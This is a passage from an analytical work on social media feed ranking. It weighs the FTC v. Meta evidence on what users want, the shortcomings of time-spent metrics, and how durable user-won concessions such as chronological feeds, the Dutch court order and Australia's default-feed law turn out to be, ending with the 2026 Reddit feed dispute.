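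That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the change was small. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that by 2025, original posts from friends made up less than 15 percent of what people saw in Facebook's feed and 5 percent on Instagram, figures Meta repeated to the appeals court. If a feed of 100 posts contains 15 from friends, a 20 percent increase adds three and a 20 percent cut removes three. A user might not notice either change. The result is good evidence about feeds with 12 to 18 friends' posts in every 100, but weak evidence about feeds with 50.

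Meta's tests also measured more than time spent. The court cited a page of a Meta presentation as evidence that time spent hardly changed. The FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) cited the same page for two other findings, that showing more of friends' reshares increased interaction in the feed and that friends' original posts were the "main lever for original posting". An Instagram presentation reported that experiments with more content from friends and family had increased time spent, interaction and posting. If Meta had judged these tests by interaction and posting instead of time spent, it could have reached the opposite conclusion about what users wanted.

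The court also attributed the shortage of friends' posts to people writing fewer of them. Meta's staff had concluded that Instagram was running out of such posts to show and that its ranking was unlikely to be the cause. No ranking can show posts that nobody writes, but the FTC's evidence suggests that the supply depends partly on the ranking. People who see posts from friends are more likely to post themselves, so if a feed shows fewer of them, people write less and the company has less to show. The effect of ranking may be modest, since private messaging would have reduced public posting anyway, but a count of the posts available today leaves out that effect.

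The holdout test of Reels, Instagram's short videos, produced by far the largest effect. Adam Mosseri testified that he could think of nothing else that had ever changed time spent on the app by 48 percent. If total time rose by 48 percent and people opened the app 10 percent more often, the average visit became about 35 percent longer (1.48 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.35). Most of the extra time therefore came from longer visits.

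Reels reduced departures by only 5 percent. If 100 of every 1,000 people in the control group had stopped using Instagram, 95 of every 1,000 would have stopped with Reels. Still, this result helps Meta's case the most, because months of continued use are harder to dismiss as a lapse than watching one video too many.

The FTC replied that Mosseri was describing a worldwide experiment and that the American results showed negligible effects on Instagram's user metrics. In the United States, Reels had taken only about a minute a day from Instagram's main feed and less than ten seconds from Stories. Both accounts could be accurate if Reels mostly gave existing users something extra to watch. In that case, the experiment shows that many people wanted short videos as well as their friends' posts, and the court concluded too quickly that they wanted videos instead.

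In a 2019 Instagram survey, the top two complaints were both about too many ads. Yet Meta estimated that removing 80 percent of the ads shown to teenagers would make them use Facebook only 3 percent more often. In Europe, where regulators made Meta offer ad-free versions, fewer than 1 in 10,000 users paid the monthly price of €5.99 on the web or €7.99 in the app. The FTC argued that the 7 percent effect in the table was too low because data from Meta's expert implied 9 percent, but either figure is small compared with the number of complaints.

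The subscription figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People can be annoyed by the advertisements and still refuse to pay €7.99 a month to remove them, either because removing them is worth less than that to them or because they object to paying for something that has always been free.

### Why unhappy users stay

A platform can become much less pleasant for a user who still spends just as much time on it. Suppose an evening on Facebook is worth 10 to someone and the next best way to spend it is worth 6. If a change to the feed lowers the value of the Facebook evening to 7, the benefit of choosing Facebook falls from 4 to 1, but the user still chooses it. Another user, who values Facebook the same but whose next best option is worth 8, would leave. Only that departure would appear in Meta's usage figures.

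Usage data therefore show whether a change has made people leave, but not how much it has harmed those who stay. That may be enough for a company interested only in advertising revenue, but a court or regulator asking whether users are worse off needs to know more.

The FTC and Meta disagreed over a large-scale version of this problem. Meta regularly surveys users on how satisfied they are with its apps, whether the company cares about its users and whether its apps are good for the world. The scores had fallen for years while use held up. They had their largest drop ever after the public learned in 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, but the FTC found no notable effect on how much people used Facebook. The agency concluded that dissatisfied users stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

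Curtis Cobb, the Meta executive who ran the surveys, testified that they mainly captured the company's reputation, and the court agreed. Scores rose when Zuckerberg promised to give away much of his wealth, and they differed widely between countries that had the same apps but different news. A Meta study also found no consistent effect of sentiment on posting, commenting, liking or advertising revenue. The court compared the surveys to asking people how they feel about Exxon Mobil, which would reveal little about the quality of its oil.

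The differences in scores between countries are persuasive because, if the product is the same everywhere, something else must be causing them. But the FTC showed that the product mattered too. Cobb accepted that people's experience of the apps affected their answers, and Meta's own research listed connecting with friends and family among the main influences on sentiment. The court acknowledged that the surveys reflected some reactions to the apps, but thought the effect of the news obscured them.

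The court's Exxon comparison does not apply to a more specific complaint. A person who ticks "I don't see enough posts from my friends" is describing the feed and is unlikely to be reacting to a scandal in the newspapers. To discount that answer, a company needs evidence about friends' posts, and the only such evidence the court had came from the experiments.

The claim that users had nowhere to go is also too broad. They had TikTok and YouTube for entertainment, but fewer alternatives for keeping up with friends. Some may have felt trapped, like many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed.

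These explanations lead to different predictions. If the surveys mostly reflect the news, unhappy users should be no more likely to leave than happy ones, whatever alternatives they have. If unhappy users feel trapped, they should start to leave once their contacts have accounts on a rival. Meta could check this by comparing unhappy users whose friends had joined a competitor with those whose friends had not. Comparing overall use before and after a scandal cannot show which explanation is right.

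The court was also confident that nobody would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago to the current versions. That may be true, but few people who complain about their feed want to return to 2015. Users have to accept or reject an app as a whole. Someone may put up with a feed full of strangers' videos because they value Instagram's messages, Stories and better camera tools, and still prefer the same app with fewer of those videos. Instagram does not offer that version, so their continued use is not evidence that they don't want it.

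### When people choose what they don't want

Even a free choice between good alternatives can be a misleading guide to what people want if they act on impulse. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user with two sets of preferences, an impulsive set for items with immediate appeal and a longer-term set for items worth the time. The user keeps scrolling whenever the next item has immediate appeal, even if it isn't worth the time.

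An invented example shows the problem for a company that measures time. A user spends the first ten minutes of a visit catching up with friends, which is worth 6 to them. Every further ten minutes goes to scrolling that the user later regrets and reduces the visit's value by 2.

| Feed | Minutes per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 50 | −2 |

The user spends three times as long with B as with A but gets a third as much out of it. With C, a user who can foresee how the visit will go is better off deleting the app. The company would see time rise from 10 minutes to 30, keep rising towards 50 and then suddenly drop to zero. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making content a little harder to put down can make a heavy user quit completely.

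More time can also mean a better product. An app that adds ten minutes of news from close friends will raise both the time people spend and the value they get. In the model, time alone can't distinguish the two cases, so separate figures for return visits are useful. People usually decide to open an app before they see anything tempting in its feed. The 10 percent rise in how often people opened Instagram is therefore better evidence that they valued Reels than the much larger rise in minutes per visit, though opening an app can also become a habit.

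In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song measured how much habit and impulse affect app use. They tracked how much about 2,000 American adults with Android phones used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less during that period, and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. This suggests that use is partly habitual, since it should otherwise have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

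Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no payment for using less. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Someone content with their time on these apps would have had no reason to set a limit. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

The estimate that poor self-control explains 31 percent of use is rough, because it depends on the model's assumptions and on people who volunteered for a study of their screen time. Based on this estimate, it would be wrong for a company to assume that users welcome every minute they spend, or for a critic to assume that most of that time is unwelcome.

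The same conflict appears in the choice of posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 American Twitter users in February 2023 to rate posts from two versions of their feeds. One came from Twitter's ranking algorithm, which relied mainly on predicted engagement, and the other listed recent posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Participants did not know which was which. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts.

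Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the posts by whether people said they wanted to see more like them. The new ranking contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but relatively more posts from people's own political side, so following what users say also has a drawback. The company was right that its algorithm pleased users on the whole, but users were also right, in a sense, to complain about angry politics, and an average of all posts would have hidden that complaint.

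For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave people a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People then spent less time on the sites. A company that relied on time spent would conclude that users wanted the toxic posts. But a separate survey experiment by the same researchers suggested that such posts attract attention partly by making people curious, and that posts can hold people's attention without benefiting them.

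In another 2025 study, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid tens of thousands of people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the November 2020 US election. Those who stayed off Facebook for six weeks reported feeling slightly better than a control group that stayed off for one week. The improvement was 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety for Facebook, and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are too small to support the idea that the apps make most people miserable. But they also count against treating hours of use as a measure of benefit, since people gave up many hours and felt no worse.

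### What short tests miss

Users can leave long after a company has finished its test. Between 2014 and 2016 the music service Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements, and kept them there for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), by Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov, reports that listeners who heard more advertisements gradually listened less, and some stopped altogether. Measured over the full experiment, sensitivity to advertising was three times what it would have been in a one-month test. A figure like Facebook's 7 percent therefore depends heavily on how long people had gone without advertisements when the company measured it.

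Running a test longer can even reverse its result. In 2022 Meta's analytics team described an experiment in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. They visited less at first, which would normally have ended the experiment, but the company kept it going. After about a year, they were using Facebook more than the others.

A test's result can also depend on whether it gives people a feature or takes it away. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect on opinions. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, often those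 of conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was off. A company that tests a feature by removing it from long-standing users may find little effect because the feature has already changed whom they follow.

This objection applies less to Meta's Reels test, since the control group never had the feature. It applies more to Meta's test of friends' posts, because seeing a few more of them will not quickly get people who gave up posting years ago to start again.

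Contact between a holdout group and other users can completely hide the effect of a ranking change. Suppose a company moves half its users to a ranking that hides most of their friends' posts. Everyone who posts has friends in both halves, so everyone loses part of their audience, gets fewer likes and comments, and posts 10 percent less as a result. Because posting falls equally in both groups, the company would find no difference between them and wrongly conclude that the new ranking has no effect on posting.

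Companies can reduce the error by assigning whole groups of friends, or whole countries, to one version. But a few dozen countries give much less precise results than a few million individuals, and users in different countries also differ in many other ways. If Meta made a change in one country but not another, it could still be unsure whether a national holiday had caused the difference in results.

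**Averages that hide departures.** Take a platform with a million users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it. After a change to the feed, 3 percent leave and the rest spend 5 percent more time. Total time is now

0.97 × 1.05 = 1.0185

times what it was, a rise of 1.85 percent, although 30,000 people have gone. With a 5 percent rise among those who stay, the company could lose almost 4.8 percent of its users before total time fell. Time per remaining user looks better still, at 5 percent, because it ignores the people who left.

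| | Users | Minutes each | Total minutes a day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000,000 | 30.0 | 30.00 million | – |
| After 3% leave | 970,000 | 31.5 | 30.56 million | +1.85% |
| After another 3% leave | 940,900 | 31.5 | 29.64 million | −1.2% |
| After 3% leave, if their posts are missed | 970,000 | 30.2 | 29.33 million | −2.2% |

If the departures stop at 3 percent, a company paid for each minute users spend on the platform does well out of the change, but if another 3 percent of the remaining users leave in the next quarter and the rest don't increase their time further, the gain becomes a loss.

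The last row adds the effect of losing people who write posts. Suppose the 30,000 who left had written much of what their friends came to read, and the remaining users spend 4 percent less time on the platform without those posts. That would turn a gain of 1.85 percent into a loss of 2.2 percent. The drop may take months to appear, because people keep checking for posts from friends who have left. A company that looked at its data a month after the change would see the figures in the second row and might reasonably tell its critics that users liked the new feed.

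### Measures that would settle a dispute

The most direct test of a complaint is to give people what they ask for and see whether they keep it. A company could show a random group of users each version of a feed for a week, then ask them to choose one for the following month, with no default. Choosing ahead of time reduces the influence of impulse, as the self-imposed limits did in the study of digital addiction. If most people chose the new feed, the company would have much better evidence against its critics than a rise in minutes. If most chose the old one and then used it less, both sides would learn that people wanted the old feed partly because it took up less of their time.

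Such a choice would not settle every dispute, because some complaints are about what other people see or post. The right measure depends on what the two sides disagree about.

| Point in dispute | What to measure | Result that would support the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Whether extra time is welcome | Days on which people return, and their ratings of particular posts | Visits get longer, but people return less often or rate the posts lower |
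| Whether people are leaving slowly | The share still active after a year, counting everyone in the original groups | The gap between the groups keeps widening |
| Whether the change harms the supply of posts | Original posts by ordinary users, in tests that assign whole groups of friends | Posting falls, even if viewing rises |
| Whether unhappy users feel trapped | Departures among unhappy users with and without contacts on a rival | Unhappy users leave mainly when their contacts can be found elsewhere |
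| Whether the change exposes people to others | Use of privacy controls, and what people stop sharing | People read as much as before but share less |

The company should ask users to rate the posts or the feed, because answers to a question about whether the company cares will partly reflect recent news about it. It should also report results separately for light users, heavy users and people who post often, because a change can please one group and drive away another.

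Both sides would need to agree on the measures before seeing the results. Meta's test of friends' posts produced flat viewing time and more posting, and each party at the trial later cited the result that supported its case. If the company had announced beforehand that it would judge the change by original posts and by how many users remained a year later, it would have had much less room to choose between results. Outsiders would also need the figures, because at present only the company can see whether anyone has left.

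## Does the concession last? Pauses, settings and defaults

On 27 July 2022 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the share of recommended content in people's Facebook and Instagram feeds, then about 15 percent, would double by the end of 2023, as Morris reported in *Mark Zuckerberg ignores objections* (2022). The next day Instagram promised its protesting users fewer recommendations. The two statements were compatible because Adam Mosseri had called the cut temporary. What users have won depends on who can undo a concession and what the company gives up by keeping it.

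### Grading a concession

| Concession | Who can undo it | Cost to the platform while it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | The company, by letting the pause run out | Everything the change would have earned, for a few weeks or months | Instagram's cut in recommendations, 2022 |
| Optional setting | The company, by moving the setting or resetting people's choices | What the change would have earned from the few people who find the setting | Instagram's "Following" view, 2022 |
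| Full withdrawal | The company, by launching the change again, which many users will notice | Everything the change would have earned | Instagram's full-screen design, 2022 |
| Changed default | The company, usually in a redesign | What the change would have earned from everyone who leaves the settings alone | Threads' move towards followed accounts, 2024 |
| Binding rule | Whoever made the rule, such as a parliament or a court | The cost of what the rule requires, plus penalties for breaking it | The Dutch order on Meta's feeds, 2025 |

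The table orders the concessions roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. It doesn't rank them by size, which also depends on how many visits a concession affects and how much it changes each one. In an invented example, 15 of every 100 posts in a feed are recommended, and users win one of five concessions.

| Concession | Share of visits affected | Recommended posts removed per 100 | Months it lasts | Average removed per 100 over three years |
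|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 100% | 5 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Setting that few people use | 1% | 15 | 36 | 0.15 |
| Default that a quarter of users choose | 25% | 15 | 36 | 3.75 |
| Withdrawal that the company reverses | 100% | 15 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Withdrawal that lasts | 100% | 15 | 36 | 15 |

Averaged over all users, the two-month pause removes more than the permanent setting, although the setting does far more for the 1 percent who use it. A withdrawal that the company reverses after ten months also removes more than a default that a quarter of users keep for three years. The table has no row for a binding rule because a rule can require any of these measures. Its advantage is that the company can't shorten the period on its own.

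### Instagram's feed after the retreat

In April 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that recommendations made up more than 20 percent of Facebook's and Instagram's feeds, and about 40 percent of everything people saw on Instagram. A year later he reported that they made up about 30 percent of Facebook's feed and, for the first time, more than half of what people saw on Instagram. Facebook therefore reached the doubled figure a few months late, if at all. Instagram's figures of 40 percent and more than half cover the whole app, including the tab for short videos, so they are not comparable with the 15 percent of July 2022.

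Instagram did not break a promise, but only Instagram could judge when its recommendations were good enough to show more of them again. The concession would have been firmer if the company had named a measure, such as the share of recommended posts that people rated as worth seeing, and published it before ending the pause.

By January 2025, Americans spent 7 percent of their time on Instagram and 17 percent on Facebook viewing content from friends, according to figures the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited in *FTC v. Meta*. They spent most of their Instagram time watching Reels.

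A drop in the share of time spent on friends' posts can exaggerate how much less people see of their friends. A photo takes a few seconds to view, while a video may take a minute. If someone spends 5 minutes of a 30-minute visit on friends' posts and later adds 20 minutes of video to each visit, the share falls from 17 percent to 10 percent, even though they see just as much of their friends.

Ranking also explains only part of the decline. The court thought the larger cause was that people were writing fewer public posts. The two effects multiply, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Suppose a person sees 100 posts a day. At first their friends write 60 and the feed shows 80 percent of those, or 48. Years later their friends write 15 and the feed shows 40 percent, or 6.

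| | Friends write 60 | Friends write 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed shows 80% of friends' posts | 48 | 12 |
| Feed shows 40% of friends' posts | 24 | 6 |

If posting falls first, that drop accounts for 36 of the 42 lost posts (48 to 12) and the ranking change for the other 6. If the ranking changes first, it accounts for 24 (48 to 24) and the fall in posting for 18. Meta can therefore blame its users for most of the loss, while its critics can use the same facts to blame Meta.

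A more useful question for a protester is what the company could restore now. In this example, going back to the old ranking would raise the number of friends' posts from 6 to 12, but would not bring back the 48. The number might rise somewhat further over time, since Meta's own tests suggested that people post more when they see more of their friends' posts. By changing its ranking, the company could therefore meet a petition for more of the friends' posts that still exist, but not one for the Instagram of 2015.

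### Chronological settings on Instagram and X

Instagram stopped showing posts in chronological order in 2016 and brought that order back as an option in 2022, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. The option came in March, four months before the petition, so the protesters could already see posts only from accounts they followed, newest first.

To see an Instagram feed without recommended content, a person taps the Instagram logo on the home screen and then "Following", as Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains. But few people would think to tap a logo, and for years the choice did not last. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, notes that Meta's apps returned people to the ranked feed after they closed the app.

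This may explain why people kept asking for a chronological feed even though Instagram already had one. At the end of 2025, a creator replying to a post by Mosseri asked him to make the chronological feed the default again or at least give it a tab, according to Hello Partner's *Head of Instagram faces huge backlash from influencers*. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported that Mosseri showed new ways to reach the app's topic controls in June 2026, but users still wanted a chronological feed of people they followed.

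Twitter has changed its mind more often.

- In early 2016 it began putting the posts it thought best at the top of the feed, first as an option and then by default.
- In 2018 it added a button that switched the feed to the latest posts, but the app returned people to the ranked version after they had been away for a while.
- In March 2022 it gave the two versions separate tabs on iPhones and always opened the ranked one first. Users objected, and it withdrew the design within days.
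- In January 2023, under Elon Musk, it introduced much the same design, with tabs called "For You" and "Following". After more complaints, it made the app reopen whichever tab a person had used last.
- In November 2025 the company, by then called X, began using its AI model Grok to rank the "Following" tab as well, and kept newest-first order as an option within it.

The March 2022 withdrawal lasted ten months. The 2023 concession was more useful because people no longer had to choose a tab at every visit. But it preserved only that choice, and X could still change the order of posts inside the tab.

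Neither Instagram nor X regularly publishes how many people use these settings. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, enough participants already used the chronological feed for the researchers to study them as a separate group. X had by then begun to remember people's choice of tab, so a chronological feed may attract a fair number of users when it is easy to find and stays on. But volunteers for a study of politics on X are probably keener on the settings than most people.

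### Why a little-used setting can end a protest

A hidden setting suits a company because it gives the angriest users what they want without changing anyone else's feed. In Hirschman's terms, it satisfies the alert customers, who would otherwise keep complaining on behalf of the inert ones. The company can also tell journalists who ask about the protest that anyone who dislikes the ranked feed can turn it off.

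Suppose that all of an app's users visit equally often and that 20 percent would choose a feed of followed accounts if asked. Suppose also that visits to this feed produce half as much engagement as other visits.

| Design | Users who choose it | Share of their visits that use it | Share of all visits | Engagement the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, and resets when the app closes | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
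| Hidden, but the choice persists | 2% | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| The app asks everyone, and the choice persists | 20% | 100% | 20% | 10% |

Users want the same thing in all three rows, but the company's loss is more than thirty times larger in the last row than in the first. The 0.6 percent figure is mostly a result of the design, so it is poor evidence that hardly anyone wants the feature, although the company could cite it as proof.

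Platforms have a reasonable case for leaving the ranked feed as the default. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and switching everyone to a chronological feed would annoy many people who had never complained. But this doesn't justify resetting the choice of someone who has asked for a chronological feed.

Even a setting that works perfectly has limited effect if few people use it. Creators still make posts to suit the ranked feed, where most of their audience is, and friends who get little response there will post less. Switching to the "Following" view removes strangers' posts but not the ranked feed's influence on what friends and creators post.

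### How law changes the company's calculation

In the game between users and a company, a company whose users cannot leave gets 1 + L if it ignores their complaint and L if it gives way, so it ignores them. If a law adds a penalty F for ignoring them, the first payoff falls to 1 + L − F, and the company does better to give way whenever F is greater than 1, the value of the change. If the chance of a penalty is only one in two, F must be greater than 2.

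Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. When a service offers several versions, it must also let people choose between them easily.

The rule does not require a chronological feed, or one limited to followed accounts. TikTok announced in 2023 that its unpersonalised feed in Europe would show popular local and global videos, as The Rundown AI notes in *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. That feed would not help a user who wanted to see less from strangers, though TikTok had separate chronological feeds for friends and followed accounts.

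### The Dutch case against Meta

Meta offered a feed without profiling, but the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom argued that its design discouraged people from using it. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), the feed was hard to find behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. In April 2025 the group and several other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European base is in Ireland. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam through a fast procedure for provisional orders.

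The District Court of Amsterdam ruled for the group on 2 October 2025. It held that returning people to the profiled feed was a "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from a free choice. Users who have to keep making the same choice tire of it and give up, which the court called choice fatigue. The court ordered Meta to make it easy for Dutch users to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice across sections of the app and between visits until the user changed it, as CADE explains in *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

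The order did not address the lack of access to messages in the alternative feed. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the court did not decide whether this was also a dark pattern, because Bits of Freedom had not asked for an order about it. A company can follow a rule about defaults and still make the alternative less convenient in ways the rule doesn't cover.

The court gave Meta two weeks. Meta appealed, and did not make the change for Dutch users until January 2026, after the October national election that had made the case urgent. Bits of Freedom (2026) reported in February that most Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands could now choose between the two feeds. Meta withdrew part of its case before the appeal hearing on 26 January (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The appeal court ruled for Bits of Freedom on 10 March. It also raised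 the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*.

Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $19 million an hour, so neither maximum penalty was large for the company. But the change was inexpensive too, because it applied only to one small country and would reduce engagement only among people who chose the other feed. Meta may also have wanted to avoid a reputation for defying courts while regulators were investigating it elsewhere in Europe.

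The case is strong evidence that a court can fix a reset after years of complaints failed to. It is weaker evidence about what people then see, because nobody has published how many Dutch users chose the new option. The orders are also provisional, so a full trial could reach a different result.

### Australia's choice of default

Australia went further in September 2026, when Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 could keep personalised recommendations or have the app open to posts from the friends and creators they follow.

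The campaign group Teach Us Consent and the Australian Greens wanted platforms to turn personalised feeds off unless a user asked for them. The government instead settled on a pop-up box, as Rintoul reports in *Social media laws*. Wells expected many Australians to choose the algorithm and wanted companies to respect either choice, according to Nukta's *Australia introduces digital duty of care bill*. The announced choice determines which accounts supply the posts but leaves their order open, as GeekRadar notes in *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Some news reports called the plan a chronological default, but it does not require chronological order or set a default for everyone.

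At a briefing for Australian journalists on 10 September, Mosseri objected that engagement could fall by as much as 50 percent without ranking, that satisfaction scores dropped sharply, and that posts from companies and publishers crowded out everything else, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. He also argued that creators would find it harder to reach an audience, as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (2026).

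Mosseri's 50 percent is an upper figure, and an independent study found smaller effects on time spent. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. On Instagram, people with the usual ranked feed spent 107 percent more time a day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 84 percent more, a drop of about 11 percent (1.84 ÷ 2.07 ≈ 0.89). The same calculation for Facebook gives about 21 percent. Mosseri's figure could still be right for other measures of engagement, such as likes and comments, which may have fallen further.

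These participants had not chosen the chronological feed. Australians who pick it in a pop-up box will probably like it more than they did, and may be content to spend less time on the app. A fall in satisfaction is a more serious objection than a fall in time spent, because users may have regretted the time they no longer spend. To find out whether satisfaction would fall in Australia, Instagram would have to survey people who chose the feed.

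Mosseri is probably right that newest-first order favours accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows 140 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post four times a day. The friends supply 20 posts a day and the brands 40, so two-thirds of a chronological feed comes from brands. If the app showed at most one post a day from each account, the brands' share would fall to a third. The announced plan would not stop Instagram from setting such a limit, or from ranking posts from followed accounts. His objection therefore applies much less to the choice Australia announced than to strict chronological order. However, the plan would also let a company rank posts from followed accounts purely for engagement.

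Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. The maximum penalty for breaching its wider duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company of Meta's size, that could be several billion US dollars. The duty takes effect after a twelve-month transition. Australians did not get the choice immediately, because the minister still has to make the rules that decide which services must offer it and how their controls must work.

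Protest mattered here, but it worked on politicians instead of companies. Teach Us Consent began its campaign in 2025 and got part of what it wanted within about 18 months. It is now asking the British government for similar rules, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). But Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, told Parliament he would repeal the law if his party won the 2028 election, ABC News reported in *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Unlike the end of a pause, a repeal would require a public vote.

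### Checks after three, twelve and thirty-six months

Anyone who wants to check a concession needs a record from before it began. The simplest record counts how many posts in a feed come from followed accounts, strangers and advertisers. In a single count of 100 posts, a true share of 15 percent could easily appear as anything from 8 to 22 percent. With 1,000 posts, the range narrows to about 13 to 17 percent. Feeds differ between people, so a group of volunteers with different habits will learn more than one person counting for longer.

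| Months after the concession | What to check | Sign that it is fading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Whether a pause has ended, where the setting is, and whether a choice survives closing and updating the app | The app reopens on the old feed, or the setting has moved to another menu |
| 12 | A new count of posts, any published figures on use of the setting, and whether the disputed feature has returned under another name | The mix of posts is back to its level before the protest |
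| 36 | Who now controls the rule or default, whether rivals still offer an alternative, and whether friends still post | The setting remains, but the feed it opens has changed or has little in it |

Twitter's withdrawal of its tabs in March 2022 would have passed the three-month check but failed the twelve-month one. Instagram's "Following" view lasted more than three years, but it would have failed the first check because, from the start, the app did not save the choice.

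If the concession is a law, observers should time their checks from the date companies have to comply. In Australia, the first check would fall in early 2028, when an observer could see whether an app still opens on the feed a person chose. The last would fall in late 2030, well after the election that could decide whether the law survives.

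## Two disputes of 2026 judged step by step

On 28 October 2026, Reddit announced that it would split its home feed in two, and some people who already had the new version were asking how to get rid of it. In July, X had begun to favour accounts that follow each other, which some users liked and others found repetitive. Neither dispute had a clear outcome by early December, so any judgement on them is a forecast that could prove wrong.

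### What Reddit changed

Reddit's new home page has two tabs. "For You" mixes posts from communities a person has joined with recommended content, and "Following" shows only the joined communities. *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the old single feed as already including some posts that Reddit expected people to like. The Following tab may therefore be an improvement for someone who wants only the communities they joined.

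According to *Reddit introduces For You feed* (Hutchinson, 2026), For You comes first on the page, but the app reopens on whichever feed the person used last. This is better for users than the reset Instagram used for years, though anyone who starts on For You and never taps the other tab will stay there.

The clearer loss was the "Hot" option for sorting posts. In *Reddit Is Adding A Popular TikTok Feature, But Users Aren't Happy*, Hawkins (2026) recounts users' reports that it had disappeared from the new home feed, leaving only "Best" and "New". Users were therefore complaining both that they could not remove the For You tab and that they had lost "Hot". Reddit could restore "Hot" without making the tab removable.

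### Counting complaints

Hawkins found objections on r/help, a Reddit forum for questions about the site. Some of them date from September, when Reddit began testing the tabs on a small group. Nobody has published a count of the people who objected.

We could not estimate how many users were unhappy by counting the posts, because most unhappy people never post. The share who complained also depends on how many users had the new feed. Suppose 500 people wrote 2,000 angry comments. They would be about 0.0004 percent of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users. But most users did not have the new feed yet. If 1 percent had it, the 500 should be compared with those 1.3 million people, which makes the share 0.04 percent, a hundred times higher.

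A second protest that week makes counting even harder, because the complaints in it are not evidence about the feed. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the site would move towards requiring people to log in, and TechRadar's *‘I knew it was going to get worse’* found users almost universally unhappy about it.

### What Reddit's users could withhold

Moderators can no longer repeat their earlier blackouts without Reddit's permission, but they can still stop working. We don't know whether many of them objected to the new feed. Their interests probably differ, because recommendations could help a small forum gain members but could bring a busy one strangers who break its rules.

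Reddit does seem to recognize that it needs moderators. In the autumn it announced the end of its RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts in other software. It promised alternatives for moderation work that depended on the feeds, but told ordinary readers "There is no replacement", according to Constantin (2026) in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*.

Ordinary users could withhold their attention and their posts. Those who see the home feed most are also worth the most to Reddit. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people who log in or use the app bring in more than 80 percent of what Reddit earns from its users. L is therefore high in the game between users and a company.

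The change is also worth a lot to Reddit. More than 500 million people visit each week but only about 130 million each day, and in July managers told investors that a better feed was central to closing the gap. Dolphin Research's *RDDT (Trans): Focus on feed improvements* (2026), a paraphrase of that call, lists what they thought was wrong with the existing one:

- Reddit's models used only about 10 percent of the available signals about users' behaviour.
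- The models updated over days, when the best in the industry update within hours or minutes.
- The feed drew only on posts from the past week, so it never showed older advice that was still useful.

Managers planned to work on all of these over the following year. Withdrawing For You would remove the most obvious place to use the results.

### Where Reddit's users could go

People who dislike the new feed could try Lemmy, a network of independently run forums that resembles Reddit, but they would have to find or rebuild each community there. It is not known how many have tried. X and Threads would not help much, because both already separate a recommended feed from a followed one.

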